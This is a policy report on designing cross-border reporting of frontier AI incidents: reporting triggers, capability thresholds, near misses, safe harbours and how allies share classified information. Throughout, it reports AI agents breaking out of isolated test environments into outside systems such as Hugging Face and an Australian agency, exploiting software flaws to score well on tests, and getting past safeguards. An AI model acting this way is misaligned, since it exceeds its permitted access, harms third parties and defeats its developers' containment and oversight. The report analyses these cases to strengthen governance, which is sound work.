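The gaps are better established, because anyone can check them against the laws. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found the same three gaps across countries without a frontier developer: no grouping of small incidents, no duty to report near misses and no way to escalate an incident because its harm is irreversible. The two teams overlap, so this confirmation is only partly independent. Only 22% of the provisions the study mapped were in binding law.

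### Three repairs

The simplest fix is a short list of events that developers must report whether or not anyone has been harmed. The health regulations do this for smallpox and three other diseases. Gomez and colleagues would limit the list to cases where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the harm. Their list has three entries, including loss of developer control, which would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Unauthorised access to an outside system should be listed separately, since companies could argue for weeks about whether they had lost control. The list has to stay short because each entry reduces developers' discretion and adds to the urgent reports that partners must read.

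Grouping deals with small incidents that have a common cause. The EU already requires it of banks and other financial firms under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures and attacks. DORA's detailed rules set several measurable thresholds for a major incident:

- more than 10% of a service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
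- an effect in two or more EU countries
- a cost above €100,000

An incident affecting a critical service must normally be reported if it crosses two thresholds. Incidents too small to report individually count together as one major incident if they happened at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause and would jointly meet the test. Firms must check for such groups every month.

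Anthropic's visa forms show how this would work for AI. A single incomplete application is trivial, but all 20 seem to have had the same cause, so a monthly check would have treated them as one event. The word "apparent" matters in such a rule because a developer that could insist on a proven root cause could describe each failure so narrowly that no two matched.

Developers can only group their own incidents. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke into outside systems during tests, and each company knew about its own cases. Only someone who received reports from all four could have seen that the whole industry was failing to isolate tests, so grouping incidents across companies falls to the home government or a shared office. Even a government or shared office would miss some patterns. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger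 an international response?* that state-run influence campaigns sometimes left no signal in any developer's systems, and that intelligence agencies and journalists found them.

For harms that occur at a steady rate, the useful signal is a change in that rate. Banks expect some fraud every month and raise the alarm when losses leave the usual range. A chatbot developer could likewise report what share of its users show signs of a crisis and alert governments if the share rose from 0.07% to, say, 0.10%. The share is a better trigger than the number of people because the number would rise as the service grew, even if users were no more likely to show signs of a crisis.

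Rate alerts will take longest to set up. OpenAI and Anthropic measure overlapping problems under different names, and companies that set their own baselines can make them generous. A better detector can also make a harm appear to surge. Regular statistics would be enough for now, since this kind of change doesn't need an immediate response.

### Triggers for capability reports

No victim or break-in triggers a capability report, and the laws give such reports little attention. The nearest existing duty is again in California. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A partner government that depended on those summaries could be three months behind. The big developers also share information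 about "capabilities of concern" with each other under a voluntary agreement signed in March 2025, but it does not yet extend to governments.

Three kinds of test result should trigger a report.

The most obvious event to report is a model crossing a named danger threshold. The threshold has to describe something testers can observe, such as a model finding an unknown flaw in fully updated, widely used software and writing a working attack without human help. Once every new model passes a threshold, partners learn nothing from reports of another crossing, so someone has to revise the list of thresholds at least once a year. The list will also have omissions. A 2025 version, for example, might well have left out finding weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption.

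A sudden jump in capability between models is worth reporting even below the threshold, because it gives partners time to prepare. The test must include enough tasks to distinguish a real jump from luck. Suppose an old and a new model each attempt 50 hacking tasks of the same kind, and the success rate rises from 20% to 30%. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of chance variation, is about 9 percentage points, so a 10-point rise could easily be luck. A rise from 20% to 60% is more than four standard errors and almost certainly real. A jump from giving the same model better tools should also count, because an attacker can do the same.

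The remaining trigger is the failure of a safeguard. Developers often justify releasing a capable model by arguing that filters or monitoring will prevent misuse. If a tester finds a reliable way past those filters, the model has become more dangerous even though its capabilities haven't changed. Containment is also a safeguard. According to KQED, OpenAI had switched off its models' safety filters for the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, so the isolated network was the main protection left. Its failure called for a capability report as well as an incident report.

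### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

Developers grade danger on different scales. OpenAI's framework has used the levels "High" and "Critical", while Google DeepMind has had "Critical Capability Levels" for each kind of risk. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that such frameworks differ on how to escalate a risk and lack a clear threshold for an emergency response. It recommends that governments work with developers on a shared definition and criteria.

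If each developer decided what to report, the one with the most lenient scale would benefit. OpenAI's disclosure threshold, for example, left out the attempted intrusion at an Australian agency. But a government cannot decide whether a result must be reported if it has never seen that result.

A workable compromise separates the duty to report from the judgment of how serious a result is. Each developer would tell its home government in advance how its own capability levels correspond to a short common list. It would have to report whenever a model reached one of its own levels or one on the common list, or when its tests could not rule that out. A developer could not avoid reporting by setting its own levels high, because the common list would still apply. The home country's AI institute would decide how serious the result was, and partner institutes could record their disagreement.

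A developer's own precautions can serve as a check on whether it must file a report. When a company delays or restricts something because it is dangerous, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, it has already made the judgment that a capability report requires. Using precautions as a trigger for reporting could discourage companies from taking them if reporting were burdensome enough, which is a reason to keep reports confidential and quick to file.

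### Near misses and false alarms

GovAI wants near-miss reporting to be compulsory and to cover training, evaluation and internal use. It cites the Hugging Face case, in which officials in California had no report to learn from. Most of the 2026 break-ins happened during tests, so a rule limited to released products would have missed them. Near misses also show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing, while there is still time to fix them.

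The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues instead that voluntary channels are generally better suited to near misses. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It warns that a broad duty to report would produce so many reports that officials would overlook the serious ones. It also expects companies to say less to each other if a frank conversation could trigger that duty.

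The Forum's worry about volume may be right, even though its members would bear the burden of a wider duty and its brief dates from May, before the summer's break-ins. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned actions in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. Those runs may have been unusually eventful, but a developer that runs thousands of evaluations a year could plausibly generate thousands of reports.

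Suppose, to use invented numbers, that developers notice 1,000 odd events in a year and 20 of them matter to other countries.

| | Narrow trigger | Broad trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Important events reported | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Unimportant events reported | 10 of 980 | 294 of 980 |
| Total reports | 18 | 312 |
| Share that matter | 44% | 6% |

The broad trigger catches ten additional important events but also produces 284 more false alerts. If officials can read everything, it is the better choice whenever missing one important event is worse than handling about 28 false alerts. Missing an intruder in a hospital network seems clearly worse than that.

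If officials could investigate only 100 reports a year and picked them at random from the 312 made under the broad trigger, they would find about 6 of the 18 important events (18 × 100 ÷ 312), compared with 8 under the narrow trigger. The Forum is therefore right about an office that cannot tell which reports are important before investigating them. But if a standard form and a quick first reading let officials pick out 60 reports that included 15 of the important ones, the broad trigger would lead them to nearly twice as many important events as the narrow one.

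On balance, GovAI has the better case for a cross-border arrangement, mainly because information shared under the voluntary alternative does not yet reach governments. In May, the Forum was still exploring how to share information with them. The Forum's objection is a good reason to keep near misses out of the urgent channel and collect them in regular batches on a short form. Companies could also keep talking privately, under a rule that only the event itself, never a discussion of it, creates a duty to report.

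### A model list of triggers

The list below has an urgent tier and a routine tier. The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches, Google's three intrusions and the cryptographic findings would all have gone to the urgent tier on discovery. The visa forms would have gone to the routine tier as a group.

Tier one, for immediate report whether or not anyone has been harmed:

- An agent enters an outside computer system, or takes data from one, without permission, including when someone has hijacked it.
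- A developer cannot stop a model or agent, or finds that a copy is running outside its control.
- Someone steals a frontier model's weights.
- A model gives a user credible help towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- An AI system contributes to a death, a serious injury or the disruption of an essential service. If investigators only suspect this, they send a question to the home government.
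- Capability: a model reaches a danger threshold on the common list or the developer's own, or tests cannot rule it out.
- Capability: a developer delays a release or restricts a finding because of the danger it poses.
- Capability: a safeguard that a model's safe use depends on fails, and no replacement is working.

Tier two, for regular batches:

- A near miss in training, evaluation, internal use or public use exposes a weakness that other developers or countries may share.
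- Two or more small incidents within six months have the same apparent cause. If together they meet a tier-one trigger, they move up to tier one.
- The rate of a steady harm leaves its agreed range.
- Capability: a new model scores far above its predecessor on a dangerous task, by more than chance can explain, but stays below the threshold.

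## Getting companies to report early

Governments can share little beyond what companies tell them. A developer can recognise a reportable event within an hour and still take a month to tell anyone, for reasons that make sense inside the company.

### Why a company waits

Liability is the most obvious reason companies are reluctant to report early. A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. After a hacker stole customer data from Capital One in 2019, the bank commissioned a technical report on the breach, and a federal judge later ordered it to give that report to customers who were suing. Lawyers who remember the case will want their companies to put as little as possible in writing.

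Companies also worry about which officials will read a report. In November the US Justice Department set up a group to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. The same group is the department's main link to the White House task force that wants developers to report incidents, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). Prosecutors may never use those reports, but a careful lawyer has to assume they could.

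Disclosing a failure can cost a company money even if nobody sues. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, lost about a third of its market value in roughly a week after disclosing a data breach in 2017. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and a company about to sell shares has an especially strong reason to confirm the facts before telling anyone about a failure.

OpenAI attributed its delay in the Medicare case to an unfinished inquiry. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, warns that reports will be premature and unreliable if deadlines are set on the assumption that the company already knows the root cause. Companies also fear leaks, since a report on how an agent escaped may help someone else's agent do the same, and every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

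No single remedy deals with all of these. Legal immunity does little for the share price, and a longer deadline does nothing about lawsuits.

### Voluntary sharing: ten years of legal protection

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was a large-scale attempt to remove companies' legal fears about sharing information. It protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", such as the internet addresses an attacker uses or samples of malicious code. Nobody can sue a company for sharing them under the Act's rules, competitors can exchange them without breaking antitrust law, and the public cannot obtain them through freedom of information requests. Regulators generally may not use them to punish the company that supplied them. In return, the company must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

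Under the Act, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, runs an exchange called Automated Indicator Sharing. A participant's computers send indicators to the agency, which passes them on to the other participants. Foreign governments and companies can join, so a warning can reach other countries without an official deciding each time whether to send it.

Few organisations use CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing programme. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022. The number of indicators shared fell by 93%, partly because one large federal contributor stopped over security concerns. The inspector general also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

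The Act's protections were in force throughout those years, so a lack of immunity can't explain the decline. Companies probably need some legal protection before they will share information, but they also need to get something useful in return.

Since then the protections have become unreliable. They expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived them in November with a stopgap that ran to the end of January. Reports differ on what happened next. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, writes that the protections lapsed again in January, while DiMolfetta (2026), in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, describes another stopgap that expires in December. DiMolfetta also reports that 35 industry groups have asked Congress to renew the protections. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack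 reporting*, expects company lawyers to get a veto over threat sharing if Congress doesn't renew them.

It is hard to tell from the 2025 lapse how much the protections matter, because it coincided almost exactly with a government shutdown, when much of CISA's staff was furloughed. Either the lapse or the shutdown could have caused any fall in sharing.

The Act would also have been of little use to OpenAI in August. It protects the sharing of indicators, so OpenAI could have safely passed on the addresses its agents had used, but it gives no protection for the break-in itself, which OpenAI had to admit.

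### Duties: the European and American cyber laws

The EU's NIS2 directive makes reporting compulsory for organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health and digital infrastructure. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification with a first assessment of the damage within 72 hours. A final report is due within a month of that notification. The early warning must state whether the incident might affect other countries, and the national response team should reply within 24 hours where possible. Countries can be stricter, and Cyprus asks for the early warning within six hours, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026).

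When an incident concerns two or more EU countries, the authority that receives the report must inform the other affected countries and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The directive allows response teams to cooperate with their counterparts outside the EU but does not require it.

Most EU governments were late in writing NIS2 into national law. The deadline was October 2024, and the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for missing it. Nineteen still had not finished in May 2025. It is much harder to say how many companies report on time, because nobody has a reliable count of the incidents they don't report.

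The Cyber Resilience Act provides a quicker way to share reports between countries. Since September 11, 2026, makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are exploiting, also with a 24-hour warning and a 72-hour notification. They send one report through a shared platform to ENISA and a national response team. The team forwards it to the other EU countries where the product is sold, but can hold it back in exceptional cases, for example while the maker prepares a fix.

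Three months is too short a time to judge compliance with this duty. Its wording may already be out of date, because a flaw counts as exploited only if a "malicious actor" has used it. OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in JFrog's software in July while trying to do well on a test, and it isn't obvious that they were malicious actors.

The American equivalent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA, which Congress passed in 2022. Once CISA issues its final rule, organisations will have to report a serious incident to the agency within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Poireault's *US* (2026) gives one estimate that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the rule and a later target of May 2026. By September 28, it had not confirmed that it would meet a third target that month. SC Media's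 *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes part of the delay to a shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security.

CIRCIA requires CISA to pass reports to the relevant federal agencies within 24 hours, but it has no comparable requirement for sharing them with foreign governments. If an attack on an American pipeline company used a method that would also work on a Canadian one, Canada would depend on American officials choosing to warn it.

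Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, cites a government count of 22 US federal agencies with cyber reporting requirements, only three of which accept another agency's form. Healey thinks harmonisation will keep failing until governments decide what each report is for, because the purpose determines the deadline and the questions. A report meant to help a victim disconnect a machine must arrive within hours and include an address and a time, while one meant to improve the design of test environments can wait until the engineers finish their work. If each partner in an AI arrangement wrote its own form, a developer whose agent had reached five countries would spend the first day filling in five different forms.

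### How aviation gets people to confess

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots to report their own mistakes. Few did, because the FAA could also take away their licences. The following year NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Wei and Heim, who reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treat whether reports go to a regulator or a non-regulator as a basic part of the design.

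NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report, and it has now received more than two million. Pilots who file within ten days also get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if

- the violation was inadvertent,
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was incompetent or unqualified, and
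- the FAA has found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years.

These limits prevent a reckless pilot from using the system as a shield, and it still attracts a flood of reports.

An AI developer is more like an aircraft manufacturer than a pilot, and manufacturers have behaved worse. Boeing's engineers discovered in 2017 that a warning light did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft. The company told the FAA more than a year later, after a 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia. Indonesian investigators listed the missing warning among the factors that contributed to the crash. A confidential reporting system for individuals had evidently not made the company report promptly. A confidential system like the one for pilots might work better for an AI developer's engineers than for the developer itself.

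Aviation also relies on accident investigations that do not assign blame. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes notifies the countries where it was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based. The notifying country normally leads the investigation, and the others may send representatives. The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent another accident. American law goes further and keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. Victims' families can still sue, using the underlying facts and their own experts.

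Under a similar rule, Australia would have led the inquiry into the Medicare breach, and the United States would have sent a representative with OpenAI's engineers as advisers. GovAI has called for independent investigations of sufficiently serious AI incidents. A cross-border investigation would require a treaty or a contract, because the evidence from an AI incident is mostly log files on the developer's own servers.

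### What AI developers have to report now

Fischer and Presta give the deadlines for the three state laws below. Rep. Lieu's office gives those for the federal bill in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026).

| Duty | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty | Confidentiality | Sharing with foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Permitted under a confidentiality arrangement |
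| California SB 53 | State emergency services office; an appropriate public authority if there is imminent danger | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation | Exempt from public records requests | Not among the listed recipients |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | New office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Unclear | No known duty |
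| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | State authorities | 72 hours | Unclear | Unclear | No known duty |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (federal bill) | Commerce Department | 7 days | Unclear | Unclear | No known duty |
| White House process (in design) | Federal officials | "Immediately" | None set | Undecided | At officials' discretion |

None of these laws requires anyone to notify a foreign government. Only the EU's explicitly lets the Commission and EU countries exchange confidential information with foreign regulators who have signed an arrangement to protect it. Japan or Australia could therefore negotiate such an arrangement now, without new EU legislation.

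The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting without "undue delay" for the companies that have signed it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The theft of credentials at Hugging Face would probably have fallen under the five-day limit.

The maximum fine for failing to report is far larger in the EU than in California. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue expects a report to cost it $10 million in lawsuits and lost sales, and concealment has a 30% chance of being discovered. California's maximum fine of $1 million then has an expected cost of $300,000, so the developer saves money by staying silent. The EU's maximum would be $600 million, with an expected cost of $180 million. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but even a tenth of the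 EU's would outweigh the cost of reporting. Fines also apply only to events the law covers, and Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the state laws' definition.

The federal bill is unusual because it covers dangerous capabilities as well as security breaches and safety incidents. It would also set a deadline for the government, giving the Commerce Department 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents. The bill's prospects are uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, as of mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor.

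### The White House process

For now, federal reporting depends on pressure from the White House. Its Super Intelligence Force, the task force President Trump named in October, told developers to disclose incidents immediately. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) traces the demand to Anthropic's disclosure of incidents involving government systems. Other companies may have noticed that Anthropic reported itself and received a public warning that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated.

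*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The task force adopted its charter on October 15, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), so its 120 days run out around February 12, 2027. Constantin writes that in November Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents.

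The companies' accord with the White House is voluntary. At its unveiling, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The signatories promised internal controls and audits, and on December 3 they agreed to deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). An auditor might find an incident that a company had missed or played down, but no announced term of the accord provides for sharing that finding with an ally.

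The Pentagon's Emil Michael has threatened to use export controls against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. That would be a strange penalty in a cross-border arrangement, since partner countries could lose access to a model because its developer had withheld information from the US government.

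CISA has run cyber reporting for years and talks to foreign counterparts, but it was not part of the project at the start of October (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Later that month it co-wrote the federal guidance on control incidents, which gives developers a voluntary channel to CISA, NIST and the NSA. The task force may merge that channel with Michael's. If it doesn't, a developer with an escaped agent will have to work out which office to call first.

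### What companies tell each other

Developers already share some safety and security information privately. Under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025, members share vulnerabilities such as new jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to their models, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their evaluations or defences. The Forum also built legal safeguards for trade secrets and antitrust compliance, because concerns about either can stop competitors from sharing information.

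The Forum says its first year led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, but gives no numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how members use the agreement unclear. In the summer of 2026, models from four member companies broke out of tests within a few months of each other. It isn't known whether any of these companies used the exchange to warn the others to check their test environments. If one did, the warning came too late or didn't work.

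The limits on use are the part most worth copying. A developer would be more willing to tell Australian officials about a containment failure if they had agreed in writing to use the report only for defence. Without that agreement, officials might use it in a procurement decision.

### Staged reports and preserved evidence

Staged reporting, which the nuclear convention already uses, is the easiest improvement to make. It also addresses the Forum's complaint about deadlines, because the first message needs no analysis. Companies should not be penalized for corrections they send promptly. Some may meet the first deadline with an empty message and then send nothing more. A fixed date for the second report and a named engineer whom the recipient can phone would help prevent this.

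Preserving evidence matters because companies often discover incidents late. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching runs that were almost two months old. If it had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have found nothing, and nobody would have broken any reporting deadline. GovAI recommends that regulators specify which data developers must keep. The draft CIRCIA rule would require keeping records of a reported incident for two years, but that period starts with the report, so the rule would not preserve logs of an incident nobody has noticed. Developers would need to keep logs of all agent tests for a set period. Storing logs of billions of runs is expensive, and logs from public use contain customers' private data, which is a good reason to start with tests and internal use.

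### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about an incident that the company has decided not to report. California's law protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, would protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation.

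California's list does not include foreign governments. If an engineer in San Francisco had emailed Services Australia in August, while OpenAI was still investigating, the engineer could not have relied on that protection. Allies could ask the home government to name one office that accepts such reports and must consider whether another country needs to know. Whistleblowing works better for exposing concealment than for raising a fast alarm, because most people will take weeks to decide whether to risk their careers.

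### Warning the affected government directly

A developer could also have a duty to notify the affected government directly, at the same time as its own. Companies sometimes do this already. Anthropic wrote to the Philadelphia police about the false tip, and OpenAI has promised Australia immediate notice in future.

Suppose again that each handover works nine times in ten. A report that goes from the developer to the home government and then to a partner arrives 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If the developer also writes to the partner directly, and that message gets through nine times in ten, the figure rises to about 89% (0.9 × 0.99). In nearly all of the remaining failures, the developer tells nobody. The direct message should also arrive much faster, because the home government doesn't first have to decide what to share with its ally.

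Home governments will object to direct warnings, sometimes with good reason. For example, they may be watching an attacker who would notice if a foreign agency reset its passwords. American securities rules already deal with a similar conflict. A listed company normally has four business days to disclose a cyber incident once it decides that investors would care, but the attorney general can delay disclosure for a limited time on grounds of national security or public safety. A home government could have the same power to delay a direct warning, as long as a senior official had to approve each delay and it expired automatically.

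Developers will not always know which country a breached server is in, and no American government will require its companies to brief a hostile government. The duty to notify affected governments could therefore cover only partners, and start when the developer has good reason to think a system in a partner country is involved. It should apply only to incidents, because a capability report has no single affected government, and sending one to every partner would spread secret information widely.

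A partner could impose the duty without American help by making it a condition of doing business in its market, as Australia plans to do. But if ten partners each wrote their own version, they would recreate the mess Healey describes.

### How much immunity

A safe harbour is a legal promise not to use a good-faith report against whoever made it, or to do so only in limited ways. GovAI suggests piloting the idea. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, would protect developers from liability arising from taking part in its reporting framework. For voluntary schemes, it also suggests a kind of bond, which developers pay at the start and get back gradually as long as they take part in good faith.

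The Trump administration may go further. A December 7 memo gives federal agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats and propose ways to reduce the liability that comes with them. Stan writes that a company that comes forward could be shielded from legal exposure from the incident itself, but would still have to fix the flaw.

Immunity for the incident itself is much harder to defend than immunity for the report. A court should decide whether OpenAI was negligent to resume testing in July after two warnings about its agents. Under a broad immunity, OpenAI could prevent that by quickly emailing a report, and Hugging Face would have to absorb its own losses. Companies would report everything, since each report would block a possible lawsuit, and they would have less reason to spend money on containment.

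Broad immunity might not even make companies much more candid. Fischer and Presta note that the main American hacking law requires proof of intentional access, which is difficult to show when an AI system acted by itself. If companies face little liability today, much of their reluctance to report must come from embarrassment and worry about how customers and investors will react, and no statute can protect them from those. This argument has weakened a little since California sued OpenAI in November, and it would weaken further if courts started awarding damages.

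Narrower protections already exist in other laws:

- **The act of reporting.** Under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, notifying the authorities does not in itself increase a company's liability.
- **The report as evidence.** CIRCIA will exempt reports from freedom of information requests and keep them out of enforcement actions. As one security executive told Poireault, this doesn't cover the underlying incident, so a regulator or victim can still prove the case from other evidence.
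- **The penalty.** Regulators can waive or reduce it for a prompt and honest report, as the FAA does, but not when the conduct was deliberate, reckless or repeated.

Heavier punishment for concealment should accompany these measures. For a year, Uber hid the 2016 theft of data on 57 million people, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation. That conviction probably did more than any fine to persuade security chiefs that staying silent is riskier for them personally than reporting.

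An AI arrangement could reasonably start with all of these protections but not grant immunity for the incident itself. Victims could still seek compensation, and a developer's lawyer would know that the company's first email reporting the incident could not become the main evidence against it in court.

That assurance has to hold in every member country. An American safe harbour does not bind an Australian court, and a federal agency's promise does not necessarily stop a state attorney general from suing. If the US government passed a protected report to Australia and a regulator there used it to fine the developer, the developer would put less in its next report to the US. Member countries would have to agree that a report keeps its original protections wherever it goes, and some would need to change their laws first.

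## Protecting secrets without stopping the flow

When a developer tells its home government about a dangerous model, officials must decide how much to share with allies. They may withhold details to protect a secret source, keep a finding from attackers, guard a company's trade secrets or preserve a national advantage. Each reason requires a different remedy, but marking the whole document "secret" hides which one applies.

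### Four reasons for withholding

In May 1927 Britain's prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, read decoded Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet government then moved its diplomatic messages to one-time pads, a form of encryption that is unbreakable when used correctly, and British codebreakers could not read them for years. Governments usually avoid such losses by sharing a conclusion without revealing how they reached it. A developer's own test results don't come from spies or intercepted messages, so in AI reports the need to protect sources applies mostly to what the home government adds, such as how close an adversary is to the same capability.

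Leaving out the source does not help when the finding itself is dangerous, as with the weaknesses in encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI found. Officials can instead share widely what defenders should do and restrict the details of how an attack would work until defenders have acted, after which those details need little protection.

A report on an escaped agent may describe how the developer trains or tests its models, which would be valuable information to a competitor. The developer therefore needs a legally binding promise that a foreign regulator will keep such details confidential. Because trade secrets are a commercial matter, the regulator doesn't need a security clearance to protect them.

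National advantage is the hardest reason for secrecy to deal with. In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing an American encryption standard discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened their design against it and, after talks with the NSA, kept the method secret. One of the designers, Don Coppersmith, explained in 1994 that publishing it would have weakened the American lead in cryptography. Two Israeli researchers rediscovered the method and published it around 1990. By then the Japanese company NTT had released a cipher, FEAL, that turned out to be badly vulnerable to it. The secrecy may still have benefited the United States on balance, but it left an ally's company designing a cipher without knowing about an attack that American officials understood.

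An agency can have two reasons to withhold the same information. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks foreign codes, so a flaw in encryption is both a danger and an opportunity for it. An ally that receives a vague warning cannot tell which reason made it vague. Senders could reduce any resulting suspicion by marking each withheld passage with the reason.

### How allies exchange secrets

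Most exchanges of secrets between allies rest on a general security agreement, a treaty on how each side will handle the other's classified information. The recipient typically promises to protect it as well as the sender does, to use it only for the agreed purpose and not to give it to a third country without consent. The agreement also matches up the two countries' classification levels. It does not oblige either side to share anything, and disputes over other matters can threaten it. During a trade dispute in 2019, South Korea announced that it would end its agreement with Japan, then backed down hours before the agreement was due to expire.

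Anyone who reads the information needs a reason to see that particular document and a security clearance, which governments grant after a background check. This is awkward for AI because much of the expertise is in companies and universities. Japan did not begin clearing people, including company staff, for economic security secrets until May 2025.

Originator control means that whoever supplied information decides who else may see it. A French agency holding an American report under this rule could not show it to a French hospital, or to Germany, without American permission. Governments share more under the rule because they keep some control over a document after sharing it. But if a report combines material from a developer, the NSA and a British agency, all three may have to give permission before anyone can pass it on.

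A tear line reduces the need to ask permission before sharing a secret report. Below the line, the author restates the report's substance for wider release, leaving out sources and methods. Since 2012 the US Director of National Intelligence has directed agencies to write tear lines for as wide a readership as possible. The author still has to write this version, though, and it may contain too little detail for anyone to act on.

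The Five Eyes countries, by contrast, start from the assumption that they will share intelligence. The 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States, published in 2010 by both governments, made the exchange of communications intelligence unrestricted unless one side asked for an exception and the other agreed. Under that rule, officials have to justify withholding information. But the agreement concerned foreign communications, so it does not clearly cover a mathematical discovery by an American company. The current rules are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether such a finding would go to the other four countries automatically. Britain and Canada do intend to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive AI reports, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

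Cyber response teams use something much simpler, the Traffic Light Protocol, which an international association of such teams called FIRST maintains. The sender puts one of five labels on a message:

- **RED:** only the individual recipients may know.
- **AMBER+STRICT:** recipients may tell colleagues in their own organisation who need to know.
- **AMBER:** they may also tell clients who need to know.
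- **GREEN:** they may tell their wider professional community but not the public.
- **CLEAR:** they may tell anyone.

A sender can choose a label in seconds, and a hospital can receive the message by ordinary email. The labels have no legal force, so a team that ignores one mainly risks being left out of future reports. That risk is probably enough to protect most incident reports, but it is too weak a deterrent to protect a method of breaking encryption.

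### Where a report loses time

Suppose an American developer finds that an unreleased model can take over a type of controller that water companies use in several allied countries. Governments don't publish how long each step of sharing takes, so the days below are invented. The last column shows the same report if officials write an unclassified warning first.

| Step | Secret report first (days) | Warning first (days) |
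|---|---|---|
| Developer tells home government | 1 | 1 |
| Officials write the document and set its classification | 3 | 1 |
| Originators and disclosure officers approve release to partners | 7 | 1 |
| Partner's staff read it and work out who is exposed | 2 | 1 |
| Partner asks permission to tell water companies | 7 | 0 |
| Partner issues advice | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **21** | **5** |

Getting permissions takes two-thirds of the 21 days, even though everyone in the chain may have followed the rules. By day 13 the partner knows that its water supply is at risk, but the engineers who could disconnect the controllers have no clearances, so the partner has to go back to Washington for a version they are allowed to read.

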